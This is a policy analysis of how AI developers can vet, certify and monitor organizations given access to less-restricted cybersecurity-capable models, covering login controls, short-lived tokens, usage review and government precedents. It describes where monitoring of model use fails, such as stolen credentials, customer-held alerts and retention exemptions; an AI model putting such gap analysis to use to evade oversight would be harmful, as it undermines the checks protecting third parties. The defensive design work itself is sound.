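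The British government chose a short list of controls for Cyber Essentials for similar reasons. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* explains that outside experts suggested many more, but each would have made the scheme harder and more expensive for organizations. The agency kept to five that would make a tangible difference against attackers using publicly known tools. Attackers who want a less-restricted AI model may be more capable than these, so a developer needs stricter versions of the controls, such as logins that resist phishing.

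Woods and Seymour would object to this approach. They argue that rules requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, because the benefit depends on how well an organization implements them. This is a good argument against a form with the question "Do you use multi-factor authentication?", but a weaker one against a rule that covers a few dozen named accounts and lets the developer test them. The insurers' results suggest that full coverage is a large part of implementing a control well.

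A short list of required controls is useful even for applicants with a certificate. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organizations that were certified to ISO/IEC 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five basic controls in Cyber Essentials. The sample is small, but these organizations had no reason to make themselves look worse. Companies choose their own controls under ISO/IEC 27001, so a certified company can lack one that the developer considers essential.

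The list offers little protection against misuse. None of these studies measured whether background checks or logs stop an approved employee from attacking someone else's systems. The employer's insurance claims wouldn't show such attacks, because the victim is usually another company.

### Fifty organizations or two hundred

The risk to a program grows with the number of organizations it admits, as it does with the number of individual users. Suppose each organization has a 2% chance per year of losing control of its access, and certification cuts this to 1%, which probably overstates its effect. Suppose also that losses are independent, so one organization's loss doesn't make another's more likely.

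| Organizations admitted | Chance of at least one loss in a year, uncertified | Chance of at least one loss in a year, certified | Expected losses, uncertified | Expected losses, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 40% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 98% | 87% | 4 | 2 |

Among 50 organizations, certification lowers the risk enough that the program might well go a year without a loss. Among 200, the developer should expect a loss with or without certification. Certification would have to cut each organization's risk by 87%, to about 0.26%, to bring the chance of a loss among 200 down to 40%. The evidence on certification is too weak to guarantee a reduction that large.

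In the larger program, the value of certification depends on how much damage one theft could do. If a single theft could lead to a catastrophe, certification helps little, because it only lowers the chance of at least one theft from 98% to 87%. If each theft does limited damage that the developer can stop by withdrawing access, the expected number of thefts matters more, and certification still halves it.

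In this example, the number of organizations admitted affects expected losses more than certification does. Admitting 50 uncertified organizations leads to one expected loss, compared with two for 200 certified ones. A developer should therefore decide how many organizations need access to its dangerous capabilities before deciding which certificates to require.

Losses are not really independent, because many organizations use the same login providers, security software and contractors. For a given risk per organization, shared suppliers make both a year with no losses and a year with many losses more likely. In the Microsoft theft, for example, one stolen key opened mailboxes at 22 organizations. A developer could check its own program for this danger by asking which outside companies can create or reset accounts for its approved users. If 120 of the 200 name the same company, that company's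 security deserves more attention than any single applicant's.

Admitting fewer organizations also has a drawback, because the 150 left out may be hospitals and water companies that need to find flaws in their software before attackers do. Many of them could instead use a product that only suggests patches. The developer would then have far fewer accounts to protect, although a break-in at the company selling the product could affect all of its customers.

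## Monitoring an organization after it is admitted

A developer that admits 200 organizations should expect some of them to lose control of their access, whatever certificates they hold, and the damage will depend partly on how soon the developer notices. To help it notice, the organization can send regular reports, an outside firm can scan the organization's public systems, the developer's software can check settings before it allows access, and the developer can review what people ask the model to do. The table shows how these methods apply to four problems.

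| Problem after admission | Reports | Outside scan | Enforced settings | Review of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator starts allowing password-only logins | Perhaps, in the next report | No | Yes, if the developer can see how people log in | No |
| A public web server misses an urgent update | Perhaps | Often | No | No |
| A thief copies a key to the model | Only once the organization notices | No | No, but they limit how long the key works | Perhaps, if the thief uses the model differently |
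| An approved tester attacks a company that never agreed to a test | Only if the employer finds out and admits it | No | No | Perhaps |

### Reports from the organization

FedRAMP has the most detailed reporting rules of the schemes a developer might copy. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, FedRAMP itself criticized its older "continuous monitoring" as little more than periodic vulnerability scans. Under the 2026 rules, a cloud provider must send an *ongoing certification report* every quarter. The report covers changes to the certification evidence, known flaws the provider has accepted, major changes to the service, and new advice on using it securely. The provider also lists the agencies that use the service directly and any incidents it has reported, or attests that there were none.

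Some changes can't wait for the next quarter, so FedRAMP sorts significant changes into three groups:

- *Routine recurring* changes, such as regular repairs of known flaws, need no notice.
- *Adaptive* changes don't recur routinely but bring no substantial new risk. The provider has to give notice within 10 business days of finishing them.
- *Transformative* changes could alter an agency's judgment of the risk. The provider has to give notice 30 business days before starting, send final plans 10 business days before, and report again after finishing the work and after checking it.

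If an AI customer replaced its testing team's laptops with newer ones, the change would probably be routine. Moving the team to a new login system would be transformative because it could change who can reach the AI model. Six weeks' notice would give the developer time to ask about the move.

FedRAMP has also changed its deadline for reporting security incidents, which used to be one hour for any incident. Providers now have between 15 minutes, for a serious incident in a service with the highest class of certification, and one business day, for a minor incident in the two lowest classes. They have to report an incident only if it affects federal customers' data or is likely to, so a provider might not have to report the theft of a login for a less-restricted model from a laptop with no federal data on it. A developer could copy the deadlines but would need a different trigger, such as "any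 suspected use of the model by a person we have not approved".

Automated checks, which FedRAMP requires for its Class C certification under 20x, can reveal a problem sooner than a quarterly report. Suppose an administrator turns off multi-factor authentication at a random moment. The next quarterly report is about 46 days away on average, and it may not include the change. A program that checks every account once a day would find the change after half a day on average.

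The organization still writes and runs the program, and it reports only what it notices and is willing to admit. Its reports are therefore a good source of information about planned changes but a poor one about an employee's misconduct.

### What an outside firm can measure

Security-rating firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan companies' internet-facing systems and sell a grade for each company. They look for outdated software, badly configured servers and signs of infection, such as spam coming from a company's network. The company doesn't have to cooperate, so a developer could use these scans to monitor all the organizations it has approved.

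*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, a 2015 USENIX Security paper by Liu and colleagues, tested whether such signs predict breaches. They collected 258 measurements of each organization's network, including signs of poor management and of malicious activity. They trained and tested a statistical model on more than 1,000 incidents reported from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. The model flagged 90% of the organizations that had an incident and 10% of those that did not.

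This is impressive for a method that needs no inside information, but most of the flags would be false alarms in a trusted access program. If 4 of 200 organizations suffer a compromise in a year, the model would flag 3 or 4 of them and about 20 of the other 196, so only about 16% of the flags would be correct. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask an organization about its security, but not to suspend it.

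The study used only reported incidents, so some of its false alarms may have been breaches that nobody disclosed. The error rates may also be different today, because companies have moved many systems to shared cloud services since 2014, which makes it harder to tell from outside whose systems they are. Rating firms have since published evidence that companies with poor grades suffer more breaches. This supports the idea that outside ratings can help predict breaches, but the firms sell the grades, and a developer can't work out the rate of false alarms from relative risk alone.

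For AI access, the main limitation is that a scan of public systems reveals little about a tester's laptop. A five-person consultancy may have nothing to scan except a website hosted on another company's servers, so a clean grade would be almost meaningless. A large utility's grade would be more useful, because an intruder could break into one of its public servers and move from there toward the testing team's computers.

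### Conditions that the developer's software enforces

A developer can check some settings with its own software instead of relying on reports. In Anthropic's Claude Console, an administrator turns on a program for a workspace and sees which requirements the workspace fails. The workspace stays inactive until the administrator fixes the failures. If an organization in one of the two higher tiers exceeds its seat limit, Anthropic suspends the program in every workspace until the number is back within the limit. A company that gives a 76th person Red Team Access would therefore stop the work of the other 75, and those users would probably raise the problem before Anthropic needed to.

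Anthropic also enforces its rule on storing prompts by refusing requests. When an organization without the required data retention sends a request to Fable 5, the system returns an error, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

OpenAI leaves reduced safeguards off by default, even after it approves an organization. An owner has to turn them on for particular users or projects, and in some products the user also has to turn them on before making a request. This is sensible because a thief or careless colleague who gets into an approved organization's account may end up in a project that still has ordinary safeguards.

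These conditions apply to every request and don't depend on anyone's honesty, so a developer should prefer them to attestations wherever it has the choice. But they may not work the same way for every customer. According to Anthropic, in October customers of Claude Platform on AWS, which offers Claude through Amazon's cloud, received their approved access in every workspace, while Console administrators chose the workspaces one by one.

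### How phishing-resistant login works

Two of the most useful conditions concern how people and software prove who they are. Beyond Identity, which sells passwordless login, lists one-time codes, text messages and push notifications among the login methods that attackers can phish. All of them let a person approve a login without knowing for certain which website they are on. Phishing-resistant login leaves that check to the device:

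1. When an employee registers a hardware key with a website, the device creates two linked numbers. It keeps the private one and gives the website the public one.
2. At each login, the website sends a new random message.
3. The browser passes this message to the device together with the website's real address. The device signs only for the address where the employee registered it.
4. The website uses the public number to check the signature.

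A fake login page has a different address, so the device has no matching private number and produces nothing a thief could pass on to the real site. But the method protects only the login, so it can't stop malicious software from using a session the employee has already opened.

### Replacing stored keys with short-lived tokens

Software can't touch a hardware key, so companies have usually given it an API key, which a programmer stores where the software can read it. Thieves search for these stored secrets on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials developers had left in them.

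Workload Identity Federation, the replacement that Anthropic recommends, works roughly like this:

1. An administrator tells Anthropic which login system the company uses for its software, and which programs may have access.
2. When a program needs Claude, it gets a signed statement of its identity from the company's login system.
3. The program sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature and the administrator's rules.
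4. Anthropic returns a *token*, a temporary credential with limited permissions.
5. The program renews the token before it expires. According to AppSec Adventures' *Claude Platform documentation about Workload Identity Federation* (2026), it should try two minutes before expiry and must do so by 30 seconds before.

The company no longer has a long-lived key to leave in an app or a shared file. Anthropic supports login systems that follow OpenID Connect, a common standard, which means many companies can use one they already have.

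Shortening a key's lifetime reduces the time a thief can use a stolen copy. If a key lasts *L* days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the time left is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *L* days, so it averages *L*/2. The table uses a one-hour token as an example.

| Lifetime | Longest possible use after theft | Average | Chance that it still works three hours after theft |
|---|---|---|---|
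| One year | 365 days | 182.5 days | 99.97% |
| One week | 7 days | 3.5 days | 98% |
| One hour | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 0% |

Replacing keys every week instead of every year cuts the average time a stolen key remains usable by a factor of 52. In one group of break-ins, criminals stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Weekly replacement would have disabled that key at least two weeks earlier.

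Weekly replacement does much less against a fast attack. Anthropic also describes a criminal who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, and a key replaced weekly would almost always stay valid that long. The ban on API keys in Defense Access from December 15 is therefore a bigger improvement than it may appear, since the seven-day limit had dealt only with the longest thefts.

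The calculation assumes the thief has only a copy of the credential. A thief who still controls the company's server can keep requesting new tokens, and one who controls its login system can create an identity for a program that doesn't exist. Short lifetimes therefore make the login system more important to protect.

### Which attested controls software can verify

Anthropic's software already checks some of the controls that applicants attest to, and could check several others if customers cooperated.

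| Attested control | Could the developer's software verify it? | What the developer still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| No API keys, or keys that expire within seven days | Yes, and the Claude Console already enforces this | Whether a thief controls the software that receives the tokens |
| Single sign-on | Yes, by accepting no other kind of login | How well the organization protects its login system |
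| Company-domain accounts | Yes, by comparing email addresses | Whether the person still works there |
| Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication | Yes, if the developer runs the login. Otherwise it depends on what the customer's login system reports | Whether the customer allows exceptions |
| Organization-controlled devices | Partly, by requiring a digital certificate on each device | Who is using the device |
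| Malware protection | Partly, if the customer's device-management system shares its data | Whether anyone responds to the warnings |
| Limits on outbound network connections | Barely. The developer sees where a request comes from, but not what else the laptop can reach | What the firewall allows |
| Background checks | No | Whether the organization did them and what it found |

Automatic answers from the customer's own login or device system are still evidence supplied by the customer. An administrator who wanted to deceive the developer could probably make an unprotected laptop look protected. But that takes deliberate effort, whereas someone may sign an inaccurate form merely through carelessness.

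Background checks become harder to rely on over time. An approved company can add new team members without applying again, although Anthropic requires each of them to meet the tier's security conditions. If a team of 40 replaces a quarter of its members at random each year, 17 or 18 of the 40 will be new two years after the company signs its attestation. Once a year, a developer could choose five people and ask the company for proof that it had screened them. The proof would give only the date and the name of the screening firm, so it would reveal little about anyone's private life.

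### Reviewing how people use the model

Reviewing how an organization uses the model is the only form of monitoring that checks directly for misuse. The developer stores prompts and answers for a limited time, automated systems search them for signs of harm, and a person examines what the systems flag.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. This includes those of most customers who previously had *zero data retention*, under which Anthropic stored neither. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. For example, a request to scan a server may be harmless by itself, but not when it is followed by hundreds of others aimed at unrelated companies.

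By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. If a victim reports an attack 45 days later, the unflagged prompts that might explain it will usually be gone.

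Stored requests can also help reveal a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behavior. For instance, if a key has only been used to review one bank's code, its use to probe a retailer should attract attention.

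### How often developers catch misuse

The published evidence shows that Anthropic catches some serious misuse, but not what share of it. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only a subset of its bans. Calculating the share caught would also require the total number of such accounts, including those never detected. Nobody outside Anthropic knows that total, and Anthropic presumably doesn't either.

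In September 2026, Anthropic published cases of misuse that it had disrupted since the previous December, including espionage and extortion. It banned the accounts in every case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Only one case, of illicit distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is only mildly reassuring about the strongest models, because far fewer people had access to Mythos than to the older models, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it found.

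A system that screened only for harmful requests would have flagged little in the Mythos Preview case, because the group reportedly avoided offensive tasks. A developer also needs to look for signs that the wrong person is using an account, such as a new device or an unfamiliar network.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a case in which it removed an approved organization from its cybersecurity program for misuse. SK Telecom's removal had a different cause. Approved organizations may be behaving well, the monitoring may be missing their misuse, or developers may prefer to handle such cases privately. Publishing the number of suspensions each year, without names, would help distinguish between these explanations.

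A developer could also measure its detection rate by asking trusted testers to imitate misuse in a controlled setting. If the monitors caught 18 of 20 attempts, the measured rate would be 90%, although with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The result would also apply only to the kinds of misuse the testers thought of. It would still be much more informative than a count of bans.

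### Keeping customers' vulnerabilities confidential

The most serious objection to reviewing how organizations use a model is that the stored prompts are themselves dangerous. A penetration tester's conversations may contain unfixed flaws in a client's systems and working exploits for them. If a developer stores 30 days of such conversations from 200 organizations, intelligence agencies would want to obtain them. The 30-day limit on storage also helps testers less than other customers, because automated systems are likely to flag exploits, and Anthropic may keep flagged material for longer.

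Anthropic limits who can read the data, which answers part of this objection. Customers can also encrypt some of their data with a key they control, and their cloud provider then records each time Anthropic uses the key, according to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* A company can turn on retention only for the workspace that uses a Mythos-class model and keep its other work under zero retention.

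Many regulated companies still found data retention hard to accept. Anthropic called the policy "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" in an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It argued that the data was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, but it exempted some organizations, which can use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work with no retention.

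An exemption from monitoring is easiest to justify for a large bank, which Anthropic can identify with confidence and which monitors its own staff. But a bank's credentials are as useful to a thief as anyone else's, and Anthropic itself argues that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring. An exemption therefore removes a protection against the misuse of stolen credentials, which even a careful bank can't rule out.

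The program requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, did not allow it. Anthropic therefore limited the program on Bedrock to organizations that had negotiated an exemption from data retention, for which human review was not required. Ordinary customers could not join through Bedrock, even if they were willing to have their requests reviewed.

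### Monitoring data that the customer keeps

Both companies are now trying to monitor use without holding the data themselves. Under Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the customer keeps prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys, and Anthropic's automated systems search them for patterns across requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system went into public beta in late November 2026, with support for Bedrock. At the start of December, Anthropic's instructions for the Cyber Verification Program still described the system as forthcoming.

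When the system finds a possible threat, it sends the customer's security team an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The team can then look up the conversations in its own storage. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the safeguards and the data stays within Amazon's systems.

OpenAI's equivalent is *Private Safety Processing*. The customer receives each alert in full, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the conversations to appeal. Projects with zero data retention need this system to use GPT-6 Cyber.

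The important difference is who can act on an alert. In its announcement, Anthropic says that flags go to the customer, whose "people take it from there", but does not say whether Anthropic also learns of them. If Anthropic does not learn of them, the review of use becomes another form of self-reporting. This would work well against a thief using a stolen login, whom the customer also wants to stop, but badly when the company itself is misusing the model or when the tester responsible is also the person who reads the alerts. OpenAI's signal avoids this problem, but a category and a severity may not be enough to tell an attack from an authorized test.

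As a reasonable compromise, the developer could receive the same limited signal and require an answer from someone outside the testing team. That person could confirm that the target's owner had given permission, without naming the flaw. A five-person consultancy may have no one outside the testing team, so the developer might have to ask the client instead.

### False alarms on legitimate work

Approved testers make many requests that look like attacks because they are authorized attacks. Any system that judges requests by their content will therefore produce more false alarms for a red team than for an accounting department. Both companies warn approved users that safeguards may still block some legitimate work.

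A blog post by AppSec Santa (2026) describes the same problem arising before approval. Claude's safeguards interrupted the analysis of a computer worm, and the work could continue once Anthropic approved the organization. "Nothing about the worm changed," the author wrote. The author thought the system should work this way, with a fast filter that stops anything suspicious and a slower review that considers who is asking. The post is one satisfied user's account, so it doesn't show how often the filter is wrong.

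For approved organizations, a developer can make its mistakes less harmful by flagging more requests for review and blocking fewer. A mistaken block could stop a hospital's security team from analyzing malware while it is spreading, whereas a reviewer may need only a few minutes to clear a mistaken flag. Anthropic gives clearing false alarms as one reason for involving human reviewers. Blocking still makes sense for the few activities that no tier allows, such as extortion, and for anything that could do irreversible damage before a reviewer sees it.

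## Designing an access rule and deciding three sample applications

A developer that can notice misuse and withdraw access quickly can reasonably admit some applicants it isn't completely sure about. How many it should admit depends on the harm one of them could do before losing access, and on the good that refused applicants would have done with the model. US agencies faced similar choices when they made security a condition of access to human genomic data, advanced AI chips and dangerous pathogens.

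### Genomic data: attestation with a repair plan

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supports repositories of human genetic data that researchers must apply to use. Since January 25, 2025, approved users have had to attest that the systems they use to open or store the data meet NIST Special Publication 800-171, the standard behind CMMC Level 2.

The requirement is less strict than it sounds. According to COGR's *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025), an institution could comply despite gaps if it had done its best, compared its systems with the standard (or with ISO/IEC 27001) and written a plan to close the remaining gaps. University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025) confirms that an institution with such a plan could attest from the first day. CMMC sets a minimum score and doesn't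 let companies defer the most important requirements, but NIH appears to have done neither. COGR, which represents research universities, also points out that the person attesting is often the lead researcher, who may know little about the university's servers. An AI developer should want the attestation signed by someone who can change the security settings on the systems it covers.

There is no published evidence that the requirement reduced violations. The best data, in GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), predate the requirement and cover 40 violations that NIH confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were only failures to cite a database. In another ten, researchers used data for work that their approval or the data's conditions didn't allow. Seven were security breaches, such as compromised servers. A security standard could have helped with the seven breaches but not with the ten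 cases of misuse.

These numbers probably undercount breaches. NIH learned of violations from researchers' yearly renewal requests and project reports, or from researchers and whistleblowers who came forward. It did not proactively check whether users had the required security measures, and a progress report is less likely to reveal a stolen file than an unapproved study. In September 2025 NIH told its repositories to log and audit use and to verify researchers' identities, and GAO then closed its recommendation for better monitoring.

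HHS Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health To Strengthen Controls* found that NIH had not considered the risk from foreign researchers and expected them to protect the data under signed agreements. In April 2024 NIH switched to a ban, telling its committees to reject every new request from China and five other countries. GAO reports that the committees had been approving about 78% of requests from those countries, much the same as from everywhere else, and that none of the 40 confirmed violations involved those countries. NIH had doubts about some applicants' identities and said it could not carefully review an average of more than 2,500 such requests a year. A blanket ban takes little work to run, and applicants can't easily evade it by filling in a form well, but it also refuses every honest applicant in the group.

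### AI chips: FedRAMP's standard without its certificate

On January 13, 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *AI Diffusion Rule* on exports of advanced AI chips. Under the rule, a company could obtain trusted status for its data centers and then import chips without a separate license for each order. The data centers had to meet FedRAMP High's security requirements, plus nine further controls from the NIST catalogue that FedRAMP draws on. An assessor that had already taken a cloud provider through FedRAMP High had to confirm their compliance every year.

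The data center did not need a FedRAMP certificate, so it didn't need a federal agency as a customer. BIS used FedRAMP's standard and assessors but set the boundary of the assessment to suit its own purpose. An AI developer could do the same, setting the boundary around the laptops and accounts used to access its model.

The test also covered more than security. FedRAMP High appeared in one of the rule's 19 numbered guidelines, while others covered foreign ownership, military ties, staff vetting, prohibited uses and a report every six months on where the chips were. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) also describes limits on quantity. A company based in the United States or one of 18 favored places could put at most 25% of its AI computing power outside that group, and at most about 7% in any single country outside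 it. Buyers in most countries could avoid the whole process if they bought no more than roughly 1,700 chips a year.

Nobody knows whether this would have worked, because BIS began withdrawing the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with its licensing requirements. Data centers would have had until January 2026 to meet the security conditions. An older system of trusted data centers, dating from October 2024, stayed in force, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework*.

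### Pathogens: registration, vetting and inspection

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory has to register, the FBI checks each person who will have access, and government inspectors visit. This is the most demanding of the three systems and the only one that routinely vets individuals.

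The Federal Select Agent Program is also fairly quick. It reports that in 2024 it carried out 196 inspections, issued every final inspection report within its target of 30 business days, and denied access to 18 individuals (Federal Select Agent Program (2025)). These figures measure the program's activity. They don't show whether any of the 18 would have misused a pathogen, or how many dangerous people passed.

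Two of the Federal Select Agent Program's practices would be useful to an AI developer. People whom the FBI classes as "restricted persons" can appeal, as the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General noted when it reviewed the vetting. The program also grades violations in its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, from low-risk findings to those that can stop a laboratory's work immediately.

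### Steps 1 to 3: the capability, the failures and the controls

The developer should first grade the capability by how much damage a stranger could do with the model before anyone noticed. A product that only returns suggested patches needs few conditions. Confirming that a suspected flaw is real needs more conditions, writing working exploits needs still more, and testing power grids needs the most.

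Four grades seem about right. A single grade would be simpler to run, but the developer would have to set it for the worst case and refuse people who want much less. If there were too many, applicants and reviewers would argue about which grade a task belongs to.

**The developer should list the failures the rule must prevent.** The most likely ones differ by applicant. A bank is easy to identify but has many staff and contractors whose credentials someone could steal. With an unknown testing firm, the main worries are that it is a front for criminals or that an employee attacks a target without permission. The list keeps the rule short because the developer can drop any control that doesn't address a failure on it. For example, CMMC's requirement to escort visitors protects paper documents and unattended screens in an office, so it does little for a firm whose testers all work from home.

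**The rule should require the fewest controls that address them.** Small organizations can meet a short list and the developer can check it, though a longer list would close more gaps, and an attacker needs only one. NIH (2025) made a similar choice when it proposed minimum conditions for outside repositories of sensitive human data. Repositories would have to review each request in advance, authenticate the person asking, restrict sharing with certain countries, and use a security standard such as 800-171. Registration alone would not count as controlled access.

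For exploit development, a reasonable rule would first require proof of identity, then phishing-resistant login, short-lived credentials, up-to-date and monitored devices, a named list of users, and written permission from the owner of each target. The login, credential and device requirements address theft, while the user list and written permission address misuse.

### Step 4: what a certificate should count for

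The developer then decides what evidence it wants for each control. It should enforce a control with its own software where it can. For the other controls, it should pay for an outside check if a failure would be serious, and otherwise accept a signed statement. It also has to decide what to do with certificates that applicants already hold.

A rule that requires a certificate is easy to explain, holds every applicant to the same test, and leaves reviewers less room to favor a large customer. A criminal front would also have to fool an auditor or find a dishonest one. But the certificate may cover the wrong systems, and many legitimate small firms don't have one.

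*Ignoring* certificates would treat all applicants alike and prevent false confidence, but it would also discard useful evidence. A SOC 2 Type II report with no exceptions on former employees' accounts is a good reason to ask fewer questions about them, provided that the report covers the relevant accounts.

*Accepting* a certificate as one possible proof is the best of these options for most applicants, as long as the developer specifies what the certificate proves and checks the testers' laptops separately.

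The case for a requirement is strongest at the highest grade of access, where there are few applicants and one theft could be disastrous. Even there, the developer should require an outside assessment of the systems that will have access to the model, as BIS did for data centers, instead of a general certificate.

### Steps 5 to 7: caps, removal and appeals

**The access rule should cap the number of users.** A low cap reduces the number of people who could misuse their access or lose their credentials. If the cap is too low, colleagues may share accounts, so the logs no longer show who did what. The developer can largely avoid this by asking the applicant to name the people who need access and approving that list, up to a maximum.

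The developer may also need to cap the program as a whole. Accepting applicants in the order they apply would be simple, but it would favor organizations with staff to watch for announcements. Ranking them by public benefit would put a water utility ahead of another software vendor, but it would require more subjective decisions.

**Approvals should have an expiry date and grounds for removal.** Reading yearly renewals was one of the ways NIH found misuse. That is a good argument for requiring them, even though they take time and an honest organization gains nothing from describing the same work again. For exploit development, a first approval of six months followed by yearly renewals would be reasonable. Applicants should state on the renewal form what the team tested and who gave permission, because the developer can compare those answers with its own records.

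Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. This lets it act within minutes, but an organization can't tell which mistakes would cost it its access. A graded list would help:

| What the developer finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A laptop is missing an important update | Seven days to fix it |
| A former employee's account still works | Suspend the account and check the others |
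| The organization reports a stolen credential promptly | Cancel the credential and keep the approval |
| The organization concealed a theft | Suspend everyone while the developer investigates |
| A user attacked a target without permission | Remove the user at once and suspend the team |

The rule deliberately treats reported thefts more leniently than concealed ones. According to GAO, NIH often imposed no penalty on researchers who reported their own violations and fixed them quickly. But a careless organization could keep getting leniency by reporting each theft, so a second or third theft should count more heavily against it.

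**Refused applicants should be able to appeal.** Anthropic lets them reapply after a week, which helps someone who sent the wrong document. Reapplying helps less if the reviewer misjudged the applicant, since the same evidence may get the same answer. An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision, with a deadline of perhaps ten business days.

Explaining a refusal could help criminals improve their next application, so the developer can give the general reason, such as "we could not confirm your client reference", without revealing its methods. When the developer suspects an attack in progress, it should suspend access first and hear the appeal afterwards.

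### Who should judge

The developer knows what its model can do and can see how people use it, so it can decide quickly and reverse its decisions. It also earns money from the customers it admits, so it may be more lenient with a large customer that fails the login test than with a small one.

A government can check things that a company can't, including intelligence on who really controls an applicant. Its decisions may be slower and more political, as the dispute over SK Telecom suggested, and companies may find them hard to avoid even when the scheme is voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the "trusted partners" tier in the June executive order could become an expectation that companies have to meet in practice, although the order is voluntary and disclaims any power to license.

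A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) criticizes the order for not defining who can be a trusted partner. Early access is a commercial advantage, so the government would in effect be favoring some companies over others, and without criteria it may choose companies it already knows. The memo cites as a precedent the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a federal partnership with industry that never published clear membership criteria. Its first members came largely from the biggest cloud and security vendors, and an official advisory committee later asked for more transparency. The memo recommends that NIST publish criteria after taking public comments.

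An impostor can also learn from published criteria what to fake. This is a reason to keep some checks secret, but not the criteria. A firm can know that it needs a client reference without knowing how the developer will verify it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar division for judging models, with public screening backed by classified tests.

An accredited body would apply the same standard to every applicant, and it has no models to sell. But the applicant usually pays it, and it can't see what happens after approval. It is good at checking narrow facts, such as whether all 30 testers have hardware keys, but badly placed to judge whether a team should be writing exploits.

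Accredited assessors should check the controls that software can't, the government should report concerns about ownership and sanctions, and the developer should decide under published criteria. For tools that could disable a power grid, the government should probably also have a veto, because the public would bear most of the damage from a mistake.

### One shared approval or one per developer

Each developer could decide applications itself, or several could recognize a single approval. Suppose three developers each refuse 10% of honest applicants and admit 10% of impostors, and their mistakes are independent.

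| | One shared decision | Three separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicant gets no access anywhere | 10% | 0.1% |
| Impostor gets access somewhere | 10% | 27% |

Separate decisions help both honest applicants and impostors, because each gets three chances at approval. But the developers look at similar evidence and would often make the same mistakes, so the real difference would be smaller.

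Sharing also saves work, though perhaps less than it seems. OMB, the White House budget office, wrote in 2024 that agencies had reused FedRAMP authorizations "hundreds of times" across more than 300 products. That may average only one or two reuses per product.

Developers can get most of the benefit by sharing facts and keeping their decisions separate. One assessment of a firm's laptops could serve all three. If one developer proves that an applicant forged its business registration, it should tell the others. But a refusal based on a reviewer's doubts should stay with the developer that made it, because otherwise one reviewer's mistake could shut an honest firm out of the market.

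### Three applications under two rules

The following applicants are invented. Under the *strict rule*, a developer admits any real organization that has a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, SOC 2 Type II report, FedRAMP certification or CMMC certification from an outside assessor, and refuses everyone else. Under the *mixed rule*, the developer verifies identity and purpose, tests the accounts and devices the applicant will use to reach the model, and counts a certificate as supporting evidence. The developer can also offer a lower grade of access than the applicant asked for.

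A large bank is applying for access to exploit development capabilities for its 30-person red team. Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the data centers that run its online banking, but not the laptops the testers work from. Two of the testers are contractors who log in with a password and a code sent by text message.

Under the strict rule, the bank gets access at once. The bank is a suitable user, but two of its accounts are weak, so a thief who can trick one contractor can get access too. Under the mixed rule, the certificate helps to establish that the bank has a working security program, but a test of all 30 accounts finds the two weak ones. The bank issues two hardware keys and gets access a few days later.

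**The testing firm.** Six people run a four-year-old penetration testing company. They have no certificates, but all six use hardware keys and company laptops, and a regional hospital will confirm that it hired them last spring.

Under the strict rule, the developer refuses the firm. The firm could pay for certification, but a CMMC assessment would cost about $17,000 per employee, and a SOC 2 Type II report requires months of observation. Under the mixed rule, the developer calls the hospital on a number it found independently, tests the six accounts and approves the firm for six months. The firm must record written permission from each new client before testing starts.

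The mixed rule is also most likely to admit the wrong applicant here. Calling a well-known hospital would expose a forged reference, but a criminal front could name a small, obscure client that is part of the fraud. The strict rule would stop such a front unless the criminals found an auditor willing to approve anything.

**The maintainer** is an unpaid volunteer who alone looks after a software library that thousands of companies use. She works on her own laptop and wants to find flaws in the library and learn which are exploitable.

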